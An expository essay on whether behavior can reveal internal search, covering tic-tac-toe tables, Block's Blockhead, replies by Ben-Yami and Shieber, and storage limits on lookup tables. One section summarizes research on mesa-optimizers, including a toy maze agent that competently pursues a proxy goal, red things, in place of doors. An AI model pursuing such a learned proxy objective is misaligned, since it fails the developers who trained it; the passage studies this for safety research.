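# Lookup Tables, Blockhead and Whether Behavior Can Show Internal Search

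## What it means to search, and what it means to look an answer up

A lookup table is a stored list with a separate entry for each input, and each entry gives the output for that input. If the number of possible inputs is limited, a table can reproduce the answers of a system that works each one out. This makes it hard to tell from a system's behavior how it produces its answers. Philosophers of mind have used imagined tables to ask whether good conversation proves that a machine thinks. Researchers in AI safety ask more narrowly whether capable behavior shows that a trained neural network searches internally, which means producing candidate answers or plans, evaluating them and choosing by the result. Nobody writes the procedure that such a network follows. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good, so developers can easily see the outputs but have difficulty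 seeing the procedure.

### Two players who never lose

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show both procedures in full. Imagine two programs that play it perfectly, meaning they never lose.

One program uses minimax, a standard method for two-player games. At each turn it explores every way the game could continue. It scores a finished game +1 if X has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if O has won, and then works backwards. A position with X to move takes the highest score among the positions that X can reach in one move. A position with O to move takes the lowest, on the assumption that O also plays as well as possible. Suppose the program plays X and must move in this position:

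```
 X | O | X
---+---+---
 O |   | O
---+---+---
   | X |
```

Three squares are open, and six lines of play lead from them to the end of the game.

| X's move | What happens after each reply by O | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Center | O takes either bottom corner, and X wins in the other | +1 |
| Bottom left | O takes the center and wins; or O takes bottom right and X wins in the center | −1 |
| Bottom right | O takes the center and wins; or O takes bottom left and X wins in the center | −1 |

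Two of the moves would win against a careless opponent, but minimax scores each move by O's best reply. The center scores highest, so the program plays there.

The other program has a table of moves, with no scores and no rule about lines of three. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) describes a simple way to label the entries. The nine squares are read row by row, with 0 for an empty square, 1 for X and 2 for O, and these digits form a number in base 3 whose least significant digit is the top left square. The position above becomes 2743, and the program plays the move stored under that number, which is "center".

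The full tree of possible tic-tac-toe games has 549,946 nodes by Lomont's count, but the table can be much shorter because different orders of play often lead to the same board. Merging the duplicates leaves 5,478 positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections of a board count as one. A poster by Dubberly reaches both figures by starting with 986,410 ways of filling squares in order and removing repeated boards, then boards on which play continued after a win, then mirror images and rotations. Both figures include finished games, which need no move. Of the 765 positions, 138 are finished, so a program needs only 627 entries to play either side from any position.

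A table for one player can be far shorter, because many positions never arise from that player's moves. Lomont proved that the smallest table for a program that goes first and opens in the center has 22 entries, and built a 96-entry table for a program that can go first or second.

Perfect players need not behave alike, though. Lomont had two of them play second against an opponent that moved at random. The one with the full scored tree won 77.58% of its games, the one with the 96-entry table won 85.07%, and neither lost any. Their results differed because many positions offer several moves that are equally good against perfect play, and the two programs chose differently among them. To make their behavior identical, one has to give the minimax program a fixed rule for ties, such as taking the first of the best squares in reading order, then run it on every position and copy its moves into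 the table. After that, no opponent can tell the programs apart by their moves, however many games they play.

### Behavior and procedure

The input-output behavior of a system is the set of outputs it gives, or would give, to every possible sequence of inputs. This includes its outputs in games that nobody will ever play, so two systems that agreed in every observed game might still differ in behavior. The two programs just described would give the same outputs in every possible game. They also share a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation or history of inputs, but they use different procedures to produce the action.

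Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* makes the same distinction in different terms. The "agent function" is the complete mapping from histories of observations to actions, and the "agent program" is whatever runs inside the machine. An experimenter could in principle tabulate the agent function from outside by trying every history and recording the response. An observer can therefore describe almost any system by a table, even a system that contains nothing like one, so the claim that a system *is* a lookup table has to be about its program.

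In noughts and crosses, the board shows everything about the past that matters for the next move. In most tasks the current observation doesn't show this, so a lookup table needs an entry for each history of observations. Russell and Norvig describe a program that adds each new observation to a record of all the earlier ones, then looks up the whole record. One of their examples is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It detects which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, which gives four possible observations. A table covering every history of up to ten observations has 1,398,100 entries, yet one short rule produces the same behavior: suck if the square is dirty, and otherwise move to the other square.

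That rule is a heuristic, which here means a rule that covers many inputs and gives an answer directly, without comparing candidates. (Elsewhere the word often means a rule of thumb that may fail, or an estimate that guides a search.) Heuristics can also play noughts and crosses. A player who follows a well-known list of eight rules, in order of priority, never loses. The player completes a line if possible, otherwise blocks the opponent's line, otherwise makes a double threat, and so on down to taking any free side square. In the position above, X cannot complete a line and O threatens to complete the middle row, so the second rule gives the center. A third program, using this list, therefore makes the same move without a tree of continuations or an entry for that board. Someone who has ruled out a lookup table must still rule out this kind of program before concluding that the player searches.

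Run time is the period between receiving an input and giving the output. Precomputation is work done before any input arrives, with the results stored for later use. The obvious way to fill in the table is to run minimax beforehand on every position, as in the construction above. The table player's behavior then depends on a great deal of searching, all of it done before run time.

### The two senses of "search"

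Retrieval means finding the stored entry that matches an input, without comparing possible answers. This is all the table player does, though a programmer may well call it search, since the player has to find entry 2743 among thousands. It might scan the list from the top, comparing up to 5,478 labels with the one it needs. If the list is in numerical order, it can halve the range at each step and finish within 13 comparisons. It might also use the label as an address and go straight to the entry. With any of these methods, replacing every move in the table with a blunder would not change the steps or the time needed to find an entry.

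In the sense of search that matters for the argument, the candidates are possible answers or plans, and the test is how good they are. Newell and Simon (1976), in a classic account of problem solving by computer, describe a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of potential solutions. Solving the problem means generating something that passes the test. Minimax fits this description, though Newell and Simon note that in chess the tree of continuations serves mainly to evaluate moves, not to propose them.

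Their notion of search is fairly broad. It includes the usual way of solving AX + B = CX + D, where each step subtracts or divides to bring the equation closer to the form "X = a number". They admit that this example is peculiar because its search tree has only one branch. The narrower definition requires a system to generate candidates and evaluate them to choose between them, so it excludes any procedure that goes straight to the answer, however clever.

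The boundary between searching and looking up is not perfectly sharp. The heuristic player's third rule, for example, calls for a double threat. One program might recognize double threats from a fixed pattern of marks. Another might place a mark on each free square in turn and count the resulting threats, which amounts to a small search inside a list of rules. A search can also use retrieval. When Lomont's tree-exploring program records the boards it has already seen and skips them when they recur, it examines 16,168 nodes instead of 549,946. Because a system may search at one point and retrieve at another, the terms apply best to particular steps in a procedure. It is often better to ask which part of the answer a system found by searching than to ask whether it searches.

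An engineer with access to the inside would mainly notice a difference in what it takes to change the behavior. Swapping the scores for a win and a loss is enough to make the minimax program play to lose, while the table would need new entries throughout. Russell and Norvig make this point about an automated taxi. A program that works out its route from a stated destination needs only a new destination, while one made of fixed rules for when to turn needs new rules. A passenger who only watches the taxi on its usual route can't see that difference.

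### Intelligence, consciousness and search

Writers have used lookup tables to ask at least three questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether a system is intelligent, meaning roughly that it has thought or reason. His imagined machine that converses from stored replies, later known as Blockhead, belongs to that debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* asks whether a giant lookup table with a human's responses would be conscious, and notes that even the people who might be expected to say yes do not. The third question, and the one at issue here, is whether a system searches, which is a question about its procedure. The word "intelligent" is kept only where an argument such as Block's depends on it.

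A system can search without being intelligent in Block's sense. The minimax program does, and few people would credit it with thought. An intelligent system may also need little search. Newell and Simon report that the strongest human chess players seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while the search trees of chess programs at the time could have a million. Much of a master's skill lies in recognizing on the order of 50,000 patterns on the board, each linked to suitable moves. They conclude that search is fundamental to solving problems, but that the amount of search is not a measure of intelligence. We therefore can't infer that a network must search because it is clearly intelligent, or that it can't be intelligent because it retrieves.

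### The definition of an optimizer

Whether a system searches also matters in AI safety, largely because of one definition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. They add that being an optimizer is a property of internal structure, not of input-output behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no procedure aimed at that result. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs and picked the cap.

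The minimax program is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through moves and a programmer can point to the lines of code that assign +1, 0 and −1. The table player and the heuristic player are not optimizers, although the table player makes the same moves as the minimax program in every possible game. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, the behavioral objective, for the goal a system appears to pursue, judging from its behavior alone. Two systems that behave identically have the same behavioral objective, even if they work differently inside.

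Other definitions would not distinguish the two players. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called the paper's definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one of the alternatives. Taking that stance means, roughly, treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behavior well. Under a definition of that sort, either the minimax program and its table both count as optimizers or neither does, because they behave the same way. Behavior can fail to settle whether a system is an optimizer only if the definition depends on which procedure is running.

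Whether a network searches matters because of how it may behave in situations that training did not cover. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one its developers used to train it. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore produce the same score in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the second objective will navigate competently to the wrong thing. If good performance showed that a network searches, developers would know that it had an internal objective to find and check.

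They would not yet know how consistently the network pursued it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

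## Ned Block's case that behavior cannot settle the process

A table can copy a perfect player of noughts and crosses, and Block applied the same idea to conversation. He argued against behaviorism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in the right ways. He defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could give the same outputs to every actual and possible input, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. Many classes in the philosophy of AI now begin with this doctrine, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

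Psychologism does not require every intelligent system to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology differs from ours as one sensible engineering design differs from another. He would count them as intelligent, because he claims only that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out. To support that claim, he needs only one clear example.

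### From the Turing test to a capacity

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages for a fixed time with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Defining intelligence as passing this test makes too much depend on the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, one version of which is only 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it privately and asked him to leave the room. Block adds in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995) that five of the ten judges at a 1991 contest in Boston took a version of ELIZA for a human. Judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because of its style.

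Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. For the sake of argument, he grants behaviorists a definition of a "sensible" reply that makes no hidden appeal to minds, though he doubts anyone could supply one. Intelligence would then be a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

That definition still faces the usual objections to behaviorism. A paralyzed person may be intelligent without being disposed to say anything, and a clever person may choose to act stupid. Block answers for the behaviorist by replacing dispositions with capacities. To a first approximation, a disposition is a set of statements of the form "given input *i*, the system gives output *o*". A capacity adds an internal condition, so its statements have the form "given internal state *s* and input *i*, the system gives output *o*". The paralyzed person and the pretender both have the capacity to reply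 sensibly, although neither exercises it.

Block calls the resulting view the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly in words to any sequence of remarks, including remarks the other person could have made but didn't. Some behaviorists may feel that mentioning internal states already concedes too much. Block welcomes this objection because he aims to show that even this generous version fails.

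He also notes that the usual objections refute only half of the behaviorist's claim. They show that intelligence does not require any particular disposition, but not that a system could behave intelligently in every situation without being intelligent, which is what Block's machine is meant to show. Someone can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to imagine an unintelligent being that pretends perfectly to be intelligent.

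### Strings and trees

Block calls a series of sentences typable if someone could type it in an hour. Keyboards have finitely many keys and typists have a top speed, so the number of typable strings is finite. He calls a typable string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which every second sentence is a reasonable contribution. A very large and clever team could in principle list all the sensible strings. Block suggests that the team imagine the replies of a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha.

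The machine that uses the list is simple. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. A matching string always exists, because the list contains every sensible string, including those in which the judge talks nonsense.

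Block also describes a version in which the team writes only one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each remark that could come next, and so on, so the conversations form a tree. Here is a small one, where the judge has two possible sentences at each of two turns.

| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| Do you keep a garden? | Only tomatoes, and the slugs eat most of them. |
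| Do you play chess? | My brother taught me, badly. |
| Do you keep a garden? / Why is that? | I won't put poison down. |
| Do you keep a garden? / Since when? | Since we moved here, so eleven years. |
| Do you play chess? / Why is that? | He had no patience for explaining. |
| Do you play chess? / Since when? | I must have been nine. |

"Why is that?" needs a different reply in each conversation, so an entry's label has to include the earlier question. It does not have to include the machine's earlier reply, because the judge's sentences already determine what the machine has said, as McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Storing these conversations as strings takes four strings of four sentences each, or 16 sentences. The tree takes 12, because it holds each opening and its reply only once.

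Block calls his machines a "string-searcher" and a "tree-searcher", but in this report's terms they only retrieve. McDermott stresses that Block's tree involves no lookahead or evaluation, unlike a chess program's game tree. Block's tree is closer to a pure strategy in game theory, a plan that gives a move for every situation that could arise.

Block concludes that such a machine would have the capacity to converse sensibly but "the intelligence of a toaster" (a jukebox in the 1995 version). He contrasts it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies. A person at the other end of the radio hears each question and thinks of an answer, so the radio has no capacity of its own to reply. The machine's programmers never hear the judge's questions. They finished their work before the conversation began, so the capacity to converse belongs to the machine.

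Block admits that a machine that converses sensibly need not match any actual person, but the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say and store those replies. The idea also extends beyond typed conversation. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots, as Block's Martians do, and only finitely many such series fit into a given time, so a table could in principle govern everything a robot does. Block traces the name "Blockhead" to Frank Jackson in 1993, but the idea is older than Block's paper. McDermott credits John McCarthy with mentioning it casually in 1956.

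### A table for any deterministic policy

The construction works for far more than conversation. Take any system that starts each run in the same state and uses no chance. Its output at a given turn depends only on the inputs so far, so someone can copy its behavior into a table, as with the minimax program. If there are *k* possible inputs at each turn, there are *k* sequences of length one, *k*² of length two, and so on. For a run of *T* turns, a complete table needs

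*k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵀ

entries. Russell and Norvig give the same sum in *Intelligent Agents*, with *k* as the number of possible observations and *T* as the agent's lifetime. With four observations and ten turns, it gives the 1,398,100 entries of their vacuum cleaner's table.

A program can play a simple guessing game by searching. A player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 7. The program guesses, and the player answers "higher", "lower" or "yes", which ends the game. Before each guess, the program lists the numbers that are still possible. For each one, it works out the most numbers that could remain if it guessed that number and was wrong, and it chooses the guess that keeps this count smallest. Its first guess is 4. If the answer is "higher", the remaining numbers are 5, 6 and 7. Guessing 5 or 7 could leave two numbers, while guessing 6 leaves at most one, so the program guesses 6.

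Both programs can have the opening guess built in. After that, there are two possible inputs that continue the game, and a game can include at most two such inputs, so *k* = 2, *T* = 2 and the table has 2 + 4 = 6 entries.

| Answers so far | Next guess |
|---|---|
| higher | 6 |
| lower | 2 |
| higher, higher | 7 |
| higher, lower | 5 |
| lower, higher | 3 |
| lower, lower | 1 |

The program that reads from this table plays exactly like the one that compares candidates. The construction does not depend on the original program searching, and it would work equally well if that program followed a heuristic or read from its own table.

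The fixed limit on the length of a run keeps the table finite. If the player may choose a number up to 1,023, the game can last for nine answers after the opening guess, and the table grows to 1,022 entries. The searching program needs only a new upper limit. For any given range, some table matches the program, but no single finite table matches it for every range. In a conversation, the limit on length bounds the number of turns. Together with the judge's typing speed, it also bounds what the judge can type in one turn, which keeps *k* finite.

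A lookup table can still reproduce the behavior of a system whose outputs depend partly on chance. Each entry would have to hold a probability for every possible output. Its label would also have to include the system's own earlier outputs, since the inputs would no longer determine those outputs. Block's string machine matches on its own earlier replies for this reason.

### The objections Block answers

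Block denies that his argument assumes a machine's intelligence belongs to its designers just because they designed it. If engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. But when the string machine makes a pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, and whose brilliant games are therefore no evidence of how well he plays.

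Block considers the machine unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort", not because its replies come from someone else, as these comparisons suggest. He explains in a note that a machine with the same contents that arose by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, although nobody would have thought of its replies. He admits that he cannot say much about the richer processing that intelligence requires, but he thinks he doesn't need to, because a clear counterexample can refute a definition before anyone has a better one.

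The objection from combinatorial explosion is that the list would be impossibly long. Block calculates the length himself, starting from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences and each gets one reply, then *k* = 10¹⁵ and *T* = 50, and the sum is roughly 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still more entries than any real machine could hold.

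Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviorists offered their view as an account of what intelligence *is*, and such an account should hold whatever the laws of physics are. Block later argued that if the concept of intelligence amounted only to passing the test, an unintelligent machine that passed would be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with very different physics. This is a good reply to behaviorism as a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't refute someone who claims only that, in our universe, whatever converses like a person is in fact intelligent.

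In 1981 Block also looked for ways the machine might be physically possible. He speculated about regions where matter is infinitely divisible, so that a head-sized volume could hold the tapes. He suggested limiting the test to the 850 words of Basic English, or combining a small set of trees with ELIZA's tricks to imitate a bored and inattentive human. By 1995 he called the machine "too big to exist". This change does not affect his main argument, which never required that the machine could be built.

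Another objection is that the test should have no fixed length. The machine's programmers have to know how long the test will last, so a judge who kept going for a random time could expose the machine. Block answers that people have limits too. Few could pass a test lasting ninety years, and nobody could pass one lasting five hundred. An opponent might say that these limits come from death, boredom and finite memory, and that our underlying ability to converse has no upper bound. Block accepts that this may be so, but argues that the claim requires separating the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviorist can't appeal to a theory of internal mechanisms.

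Someone who studies neural networks is under no such restriction. For them, the difference Block concedes here between a procedure and a table is real. With more memory or a larger problem, the procedure may continue after the table runs out, as in the guessing program. Still, an observer only sees runs of limited length, and for any such length a matching table is possible.

Daniel Dennett raised a subtler objection in 1978, in response to an early version of the paper. Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. So perhaps intelligence is the capacity for sensible conversation, provided the system achieves it without such an explosion. Dennett told Block that he held this amended view.

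Block first replies that the amendment supports his view, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system, as psychologism says a definition of intelligence must. He then asks whether the system has to avoid exponential growth altogether or only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a more compact variant of the table machine might last long enough to pass a reasonable test and so count as intelligent. If the system must avoid it altogether, human beings may not qualify, since our own methods may work only because everyday problems are short enough.

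The second half of this dilemma seems sound, and it also applies to search. Minimax's work grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead, so a ban on exponential growth would exclude minimax as well as the table. The first half is weaker because it relies on the hope that clever savings could keep a table machine within bounds without making it more complex, and Block gives no worked example. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, also notes that the table machine's size grows explosively but the time it takes to find an entry does not. A condition aimed at tables would therefore have to limit storage. That is still a condition on the inside of the machine, so Block's first point holds.

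### Ben-Yami's objection

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behavior shows this and that its processing is irrelevant. Block's example would then support a form of behaviorism. In the interview *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, Ben-Yami told Richard Marshall that we judge the machine to be unintelligent because it can only reproduce answers that someone gave it in advance. Had the programmers given it stupid answers, it would have answered stupidly. The judge in a Turing test is fooled only because they don't know that the machine's capacities are limited in this way.

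Whether this works depends on what counts as behavior. If it means input-output behavior, Ben-Yami has not found a difference, because within the hour the table and the person it copies would give the same reply to anything a judge could type. Different stored answers would have produced different replies, but storing them would mean changing the contents of the machine, which no question from the judge does. Ben-Yami's position is consistent if "behavior" also includes how a system responds to reprogramming, or where its answers came from. But a judge at a keyboard could never discover those facts, and they are largely the ones Block wanted to bring in.

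The accidental machine is also a problem for the objection. Nobody gave it any answers, so it is not true that "it can only repeat what it was told." Ben-Yami could say instead that the machine can only produce what it has stored, but that describes its mechanism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions two other ways to resist Block's argument. One can deny that Blockhead is logically possible, or say that it would be intelligent because it processes information and behaves accordingly. McDermott takes the second approach and argues that the table might be an optimized version of an intelligent program. The dispute continues partly because there is no agreed account of what intelligence requires.

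### From intelligence to search

This disagreement does not carry over to search, because search is by definition a process. The table for the guessing game gives the same outputs as the program that compares candidates, but it does so without comparing any. The outputs therefore do not entail that a system searches. Someone who thinks Blockhead is as clever as Aunt Bertha can still accept this conclusion. Ben-Yami can accept it too, because his view concerns ordinary psychological concepts such as thinking and wanting, while "search" here is a technical term for a sequence of internal steps.

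The argument therefore assumes much less than Block's, which relied on readers sharing his judgment about the toaster. Here the corresponding point follows from the definition. The argument does require a limit on the length of the interaction and on the number of possible inputs, but any actual series of tests has both.

A lookup table can also copy the timing of a reply, if timing counts as part of the output. Without this, timing might expose the table, since a system that searches should take longer over harder problems. McDermott considers a judge who asks Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40803 divided by 203. She would probably pause longer over the division, so typing both answers at the same speed would reveal that the respondent was a machine. McDermott solves this by storing a time with each character of each reply.

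Behavior does not entail retrieval either. Hubinger and colleagues observe that any system, even a bottle cap, can be described as maximizing an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. They mention this to show that such an objective is trivial, but a programmer could build a machine around it. At each turn, the machine would list every possible output, score each one by that rule and give the one that scores 1. It would carry out the steps of a search while behaving exactly like a lookup table. The design would be pointless, since the machine must already have the right answer to score the candidates, but it shows that either process can produce the same behavior.

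### What behavior can still be evidence for

Behavior entails search only if no possible system could behave that way without searching, and a single imaginary lookup table refutes that. But behavior can be evidence for search without entailing it, as long as the behavior is more probable if the system searches than if it does not. The mere possibility of a table doesn't show how probable one is. Similarly, passports can be forged, but a passport is still good evidence of who someone is.

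Block accepts that behavior is evidence of intelligence. He writes that we normally find out whether a system is intelligent by assessing what it can do, and in 1995 he says that performance is evidence for competence. When an imagined critic asks how he knows that people are not string machines, he points to common sense and to experiments in cognitive psychology, which he says count "overwhelmingly" against the idea. Many who cite him draw a stronger conclusion than he does. McDermott complains that people take the argument to show that passing the Turing test gives no evidence of intelligence, which does not follow.

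*Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends using behavioral tests to investigate mental capacities. It says Block's argument does not rule out this approach, because the tests are a way to learn about internal processes, not a definition of them. It concedes that some tests could not expose Block's machine. For instance, the machine could use a stored answer to pass a false belief task, which tests whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes a similar view of tests for internal representations. These tests are not necessarily diagnostic, but in the cases the paper discusses, they make it highly implausible that the model works as a lookup table.

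How much a test can show depends on the alternatives being considered. Suppose the guessing program plays with numbers up to 1,023, and someone suspects that it reads from a table with half the entries missing and fails whenever it needs one of those. A tester picks ten of the 1,022 possible histories at random, allowing repeats, and the program makes the right guess each time. A searching program would certainly do this, while the half-empty table would do it with probability 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The ten successes therefore make the odds of search, relative to that table, 1,024 times higher.

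The same ten successes are not evidence against a complete table. Both programs were certain to pass, so the successes don't change the odds between them, and a million more wouldn't either. If we think a complete table is unlikely, we need a reason from outside the test, such as what we know about the machine's memory or how someone built it. Shieber uses this kind of knowledge to answer Block. He accepts that the table machine is conceptually possible, but argues that, under a weak assumption about what can physically exist, passing a Turing test is statistical proof that the machine is not a table.

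Even with tables ruled out, the program could still be using a heuristic, as in noughts and crosses. A third guessing program might keep a record of the lowest and highest possible numbers and always guess the number halfway between them. After "higher" it would have 5 and 7, and would guess 6. It compares no candidates and stores no list of histories, yet for numbers up to 7 or up to 1,023 it makes the same guesses as the searching program every time. It is also tiny, so an argument from machine size, which counts heavily against the complete table, does not count against this program.

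## The reply that no real machine could store the answers

Block's argument needs only a logically possible machine, but an actual system has limited storage, and a complete table of replies soon outgrows it as conversations get longer. A system that still replies sensibly when the conversation is too long for a complete table to fit in its storage cannot be reading every reply from such a table.

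### The longest conversation a table can support

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how soon the room runs out. He starts from the rate at which speech carries information. He takes English to carry about 1 bit per character, which means that someone who has read the text so far is, on average, about as uncertain of the next character as of a coin toss. With five characters to a word and 200 words to a minute, speech carries 1,000 bits a minute, or about 16.7 a second. After *t* seconds there are therefore roughly 2 to the power 16.7*t* likely things that a speaker could have said. A table needs at least one bit for each of them, so a store of *S* bits can support a conversation of at most

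*t* = log₂ *S* / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber begins with a store as large as the universe, whose radius he takes to be 6.9 billion light-years, half the distance light could have traveled since the Big Bang. He puts one bit in each cube with sides of one Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ meters. Physicists expect that trying to store information more finely would produce a black hole. The store would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, enough for 37 seconds of conversation.

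No judge could wait for this machine to reply, since light takes billions of years to cross it. Shieber therefore also requires that a signal be able to travel the machine's radius before the conversation ends. A bigger machine holds more entries but takes longer to reach them. The largest machine that meets this condition has a radius of 27 light-seconds and supports a conversation of 27 seconds. If signals have to go out and back a hundred times, the maximum conversation length falls only to 25.7 seconds. The limit no longer depends on the size or age of the universe.

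Even that is too generous, because research on quantum gravity implies that the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. Under that limit, the table could cover 18 seconds of conversation. Shieber had already used this limit in 2007 against Block's speculation about infinitely divisible matter, since it applies however finely matter divides.

| Machine | Longest conversation | Words at 200 a minute |
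|---|---|---|
| Size of the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds | 122 |
| Ten times that radius | 37.2 seconds | 124 |
| Small enough for a signal to travel its radius in time | 27.1 seconds | 90 |
| The same, with capacity proportional to surface area | 18 seconds | 60 |
| Size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds | 84 |
| One-mile radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds | 77 |
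| One-mile radius, 10¹² bits per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds | 19 |

Such different machines give similar results because the length of the conversation grows only with the logarithm of the store's size. Doubling the store adds one bit to log₂ *S*, or 0.06 seconds of speech. Shieber's worksheet, for example, has 1.616 × 10³⁵ Planck lengths in a meter. The correct number is about 6.2 × 10³⁴, so his universe-sized store is about 18 times too large, but correcting the error shortens the conversation by only a quarter of a second. In 2007 he considered an error of a thousand orders of magnitude and found that a store of 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would still cover only about 800 words.

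An error in the rate of speech matters much more, because halving the rate doubles the time. Only the judge's words multiply the entries, since the table fixes the machine's replies. A conversation in which each side talks half the time can therefore last twice as long. If the judge types 40 words a minute instead of speaking 200, that limit becomes five times as long. The universe-sized table could then cover about six minutes of conversation, which is longer than some real tests. Counting the judge's words is safer than counting seconds. The one-mile machine with a realistic storage density fails after 19 of the judge's words, however slowly the judge types.

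McDermott reached a similar conclusion by counting what a judge might type in a single turn. With a limit of 500 characters and 95 characters to choose from, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish. He therefore restricts the judge to the 10,000 most common words, plus up to 40 characters of new words, such as names, and up to ten punctuation marks. By what McDermott calls an extremely crude estimate, this leaves 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ inputs. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, so the replies to the judge's opening remark alone would not fit in it. For an interview of 50 exchanges, McDermott raises 10³⁶⁷ to the 50th power and gives the result as about 10¹⁷'⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (In fact 367 × 50 is 18,350, so the tree is larger than he says by a factor of 10⁸⁵⁰, which makes no difference to his argument.)

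At Shieber's rate, there would be only about 10¹⁵⁰ likely strings of 500 characters. McDermott's number is much larger because he counts every string his rules allow, including strings of unrelated words that no judge is likely to type. A table needs entries for all of these if it must never fail. It can leave out the unlikely ones if it only has to succeed most of the time, but even then it would not fit in any real machine.

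### Passing a test as statistical evidence

These calculations concern a table that covers all or most possible conversations. But a tester sees only a few conversations, and a small table could hold the replies to those if its makers knew the questions in advance. Shieber's 2007 paper addresses this problem by comparing the Turing test to an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science.

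In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines differ in structure, not just in their labels. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks which network it was. If the structures differ, a capable enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network could have come from either one, so the prover has to guess. A prover who guesses gets all *k* questions right with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, like the half-empty table in the guessing game, so a few dozen correct answers leave almost no doubt that the structures differ.

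Shieber applies this to conversation by treating the judge's questions as darts that land at random on a board. If most darts land in the red area, most of the board is probably red. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks. The probability that it succeeds on more than three-quarters of *k* random sequences is less than *e* to the power −*k*/16. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

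The tester can therefore draw a conclusion about conversations that nobody held, which is what the argument from size requires. Storing replies only to the conversations that took place needs memory proportional to their total length, but storing replies to even half of all possible conversations needs memory that grows exponentially with the length of each, because leaving out half of the entries only halves the table. A machine that passes many random tests of sufficient length is thus almost certainly not a table, although no set of passes can prove this deductively. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection to the Turing test and leaves open whether another objection succeeds.

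All this depends on the machine's makers being unable to foresee the questions. Shieber describes a rehearsed demonstration in which the "judge" asks only questions the program can handle. Its transcript looks just like that of a genuine test, so a later reader has weaker evidence than an honest judge had. A training set raises the same difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of adding two numbers modulo *p*, as on a clock with *p* hours. A network can memorize the answers for the pairs in its training set without learning anything about the rest of the *p*² possible pairs. A network that has learned the rule gets the same perfect score on the training pairs, so only new pairs can distinguish the two networks.

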